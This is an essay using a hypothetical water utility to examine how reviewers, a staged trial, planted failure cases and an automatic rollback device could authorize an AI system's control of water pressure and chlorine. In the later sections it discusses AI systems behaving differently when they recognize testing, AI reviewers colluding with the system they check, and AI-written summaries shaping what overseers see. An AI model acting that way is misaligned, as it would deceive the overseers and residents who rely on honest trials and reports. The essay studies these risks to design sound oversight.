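A hypothetical city utility supplies water to 400,000 people in about 160,000 homes. It has bought an AI system and given it two years of readings from the network. The system requests permission to change the water pressure and the dose of chlorine. A fifth of the water leaks out before it reaches anyone, and lowering the pressure at night would reduce the leakage. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer, and a lower dose would produce less of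 them.

The system would adjust 300 pumps, valves and dosing machines every 15 minutes, or about 200,000 settings a week. The plan works well in simulations. The utility's engineers can explain some of the settings, but nobody can follow the whole pattern.

The utility's manager could click "approve", but her approval would mean little by itself. As Lumbroso points out, a person can satisfy a rule that only requires her to accept or reject a proposal without understanding anything about it. She also isn't the main principal, because the action affects everyone who drinks the water, some more than others. A patient on home dialysis exposes her blood to more than a hundred litres of water in a session, and chlorine that her equipment fails to remove can destroy red blood cells. The fire service needs pressure in the hydrants, and people on top floors need it in their showers.

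Standard designs for controlling software agents can easily overlook these people. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that begins with the person whose request, data, consent or role starts the work, and passes through the organization running the agent to the agent and its tools. In the city, a complete record of that chain would prove that the manager permitted every valve movement, but it would leave out residents who drink the water and made no request.

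If every household had to consent, a single refusal would block the plan, as with the mosquito spraying. The decision therefore has to rest on public authority, as the decision to chlorinate the water did. The elected council can decide what the utility should aim for, and the health department can refuse a plan that makes the water unsafe. Neither the company that sells the system nor an evaluator that has praised it has any authority over the city's water.

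Residents do not need to understand chlorine chemistry, but they should be able to learn what the city has delegated, to whom, within what limits and how to object. A notice with the water bill could cover this:

> From 1 March, a computer program will adjust the pressure and chlorine in your water. The health department has set limits that the program cannot change. We publish test results for your district every month. If your water looks, smells or tastes wrong, or you use a dialysis machine at home, call this number. The council will vote on the program again in a year.

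Most people will throw it away. The dialysis patient probably won't, and a tenants' group or a journalist may keep it.

### Dividing the review

The reviewers cannot read 200,000 settings a week, so they have to judge the program and its limits. The health department might split the work among four reviewers and have each write down what she assumes about the parts she does not review.

| What has to be true | Who checks it | What she assumes |
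|---|---|---|
| Chlorine protects the water as far as the last tap | A water chemist | Water reaches every home within two days |
| Lead stays on the walls of old pipes | A corrosion specialist | The acidity of the water stays steady |
| Hydrants and top floors have enough pressure | An engineer, with the fire service | No more than one pump fails at a time |
| The program cannot cross its limits | A control engineer from another utility | The sensors read correctly |

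The first assumption turns out to be false. Lower pressure reduces leaks, so less water flows through the network and it stays in the pipes longer. The engineer calculates that water will take three days to reach the outer suburbs, and anyone can see that this conflicts with the assumed two days. Chlorine fades with time, so the smaller dose could leave those homes with too little.

Washington, DC shows how such a plan can go wrong after experts approve it. In November 2000 the city's water supplier switched from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, to reduce harmful by-products. The by-products fell, but chloramine also dissolved deposits inside the city's old pipes, which raised lead in the water far above the level at which federal rules require a utility to act. Most residents did not find out until January 2004, from the *Washington Post*.

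The health department could use this history to test its reviewers. It could disguise 20 real changes to water systems that later caused harm and mix them with 20 that went well. Reviewers who caught all 20 harmful changes could still have a long-run miss rate of up to 14%. Some of the cases should be obscure, because a reviewer who has read about Washington will recognize that plan. But if the corrosion specialist approves a disguised version of the Washington plan, the city will know before changing its own water system that the specialist can miss a harmful change.

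All four of the city's reviewers also rely on the utility's map of its pipes. If the map leaves out some of the lead pipes in the old districts, the corrosion specialist could reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion. Additional reviewers, human or AI, would make the same mistake if they used the same map. A crew digging at random addresses could find the errors, but it would have to dig a lot. Even if 60 holes all matched the map, up to 5% of its entries, or about 8,000 homes, could still be wrong. A plumber who has worked in the old districts for thirty years might find the errors faster.

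The proposal could be a second blind spot. If the AI system writes the summary that all the reviewers read, it determines what they notice, much as the filter at Anthropic determines which transcripts reach people. Reviewers should choose some weeks of settings at random and look at the raw readings themselves. Lumbroso recommends that every report by an agent list what the agent did not verify. The water system might list that it has never compared the map with the ground. This would be the most useful line in the document, though somebody would still have to check that the list is complete.

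The four reviewers have no special authority on how much risk the savings are worth. Lower pressure saves money for everyone who pays a water bill, but any extra lead would end up in the homes with the oldest pipes, whose residents may be poorer than average and cannot always replace the pipes. A panel of residents chosen by lot could advise the council on this trade-off, and should include people from those homes.

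### Two thousand homes first

Before letting the program run the whole network, the utility could try it for a year in a district of 2,000 homes, so that the trial includes a summer, when warm water makes chlorine fade faster. As with staggered drug doses, if the program harms a share p of homes, the chance that it harms at least one home in the trial is 1 − (1 − p)^2000.

| Homes harmed | Chance that it strikes at least one trial home | Homes harmed if the whole city switches |
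|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 98% | 320 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 63% | 80 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 33% | 32 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4% | 3 |

The reassuring figure in the first row holds only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the program. That is likely if a pipe bursts. But if the harm is an upset stomach and only one affected household in ten reports it, the chance of hearing about a harm that strikes one home in 500 falls to 33%, the same as for a harm that strikes one in 5,000 and is always reported.

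Ordinary illness would also hide four extra cases. If someone in 40 of the 2,000 homes has an upset stomach in a normal month, that number will often vary by six or more by chance. The utility could compare the district with a similar one that keeps the old settings, but with so few cases the comparison may be inconclusive. The utility would learn more from testing the tap water regularly than from waiting for complaints.

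Some harms take longer than a year to appear. Small amounts of lead can affect a child's development without making her visibly ill, and any cancer from by-products would take decades to develop. The trial cannot test for these harms directly, so scientists can only measure the lead and by-products in the water and estimate the harm from what is already known about these substances.

The utility should also be precise about what "reversible" means. It can restore the old pressure within minutes and the old dose within a few days, as fresh water replaces what is in the pipes. If the deposits inside the pipes dissolve, they may take months or years to form again. The staff can return to the old settings only as long as they still know how to run the network by hand, so they should practise regularly.

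Stopping the action must not depend on someone reading an alert. The delay in OpenAI's incident was two and a half hours, and in that time badly treated water could reach thousands of kitchens. A separate, much simpler device should watch the readings and restore the old settings as soon as any reading leaves the permitted range. Because the device does only one thing, the control engineer can test it thoroughly without understanding the AI system.

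### Residents who object

Some of the 2,000 households will not want to take part, but the utility cannot send old water to one house and new water to its neighbour through the same pipe. It can offer those households filters or bottled water, and warn dialysis patients individually. It can also choose the district by a published rule, such as a lottery among districts with a similar mix of old and new pipes. Otherwise people will suspect, perhaps rightly, that it chose the neighbourhood least likely to complain.

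Objectors also need someone to speak for them during the review. The city could pay a resident advocate who has no role in the project and cannot lose her job over it. She could see everything the reviewers see, publish her objections, and require the health department to answer them before the trial begins. She should not have a veto, because the residents did not elect her either, and her veto would leave everybody with the leaks and by-products.

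People who are unhappy with the outcome should be able to get a second decision. Abiri argues that people are more likely to accept being governed by an algorithm as legitimate if they can challenge its decisions before an impartial reviewer who can correct both the result and the rule behind it. In the city, a resident whose water has tasted of metal since March should be able to get a free test, an answer within a fixed time, and a review by someone who did not approve the program. If twenty people on one street complain, the reviewer should be able to change the limits for that street.

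### Could this review authorize the program?

The best argument that it could begins with the authority that the city already has:

1. The council and the health department may decide what goes into the water, and residents can vote the council out.
2. They have never had to understand everything they approve. Few councillors could explain the chemistry of the present treatment.
3. The reviewers, the planted cases and the trial give them better evidence about the new program than they have about many decisions they already make properly.
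4. The limits, the device that restores the old settings and the yearly vote keep the decision under their control.
5. So their approval permits the program to run within the limits.

The third step matters most. Engineers chose the present settings many years ago, and probably nobody tested them with disguised failures. Keeping those settings is also a decision, one that loses the city a fifth of its water and exposes people to by-products every day. If one person had to fully understand a plan before anyone could approve it, hardly any large public work could be approved, since no single engineer understands every part of a modern airliner or a power grid.

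The best argument against this kind of consent must rest on something that is true of the AI system but not of chlorine or an airliner. One possibility is that the system may behave differently because it is being reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues point to growing evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A surgical mesh works the same way inside a trial as outside it, so surgeons can learn something from the trial about how it will work in the next patient. If the AI water system can tell that 2,000 homes are a trial, a good result there may be weak evidence about the other 158,000. Asking the system whether it behaves differently in trials would not help, and AI reviewers might share its faults or, in the worst case, cooperate with it.

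The other candidate is that nobody could answer for the decisions. If a mother asks why the pressure in her street fell last Tuesday, the utility can tell her that the program lowered it and that the limits allowed this, but not why the program did it. Citizens accept a council's authority partly because they can demand its reasons and argue with them, and Abiri holds that a system whose decisions nobody can explain looks arbitrary even when it works. He accepts substitutes for explaining every decision, though, and the mother could get several of them, including published principles, short explanations of the most important decisions, and a predictable way to contest decisions.

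The first argument remains, and it is the stronger of the two. The city can weaken it a good deal by changing what it approves. The utility could have the AI system write a fixed set of rules instead of running the network. The rules might set, for example, how far to lower the pressure at each hour for a given level of demand. They might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but they could not work better during a trial than afterwards unless someone had written that into them. The control engineer could search for any rule that depends on the date or the district, and test the whole set on readings from places the AI system had no data on.

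On the evidence available in late 2026, a council could reasonably approve such a set of rules for the 2,000 homes, and later for the city, if the tests went well. It would have much weaker grounds for approving an AI system that keeps adjusting its own rules, because the reviewers would not have examined the changed rules. The utility will find this frustrating, since a system that keeps learning would probably save more water, but it can still submit each revision as a new request, with new planted flaws and a new trial.
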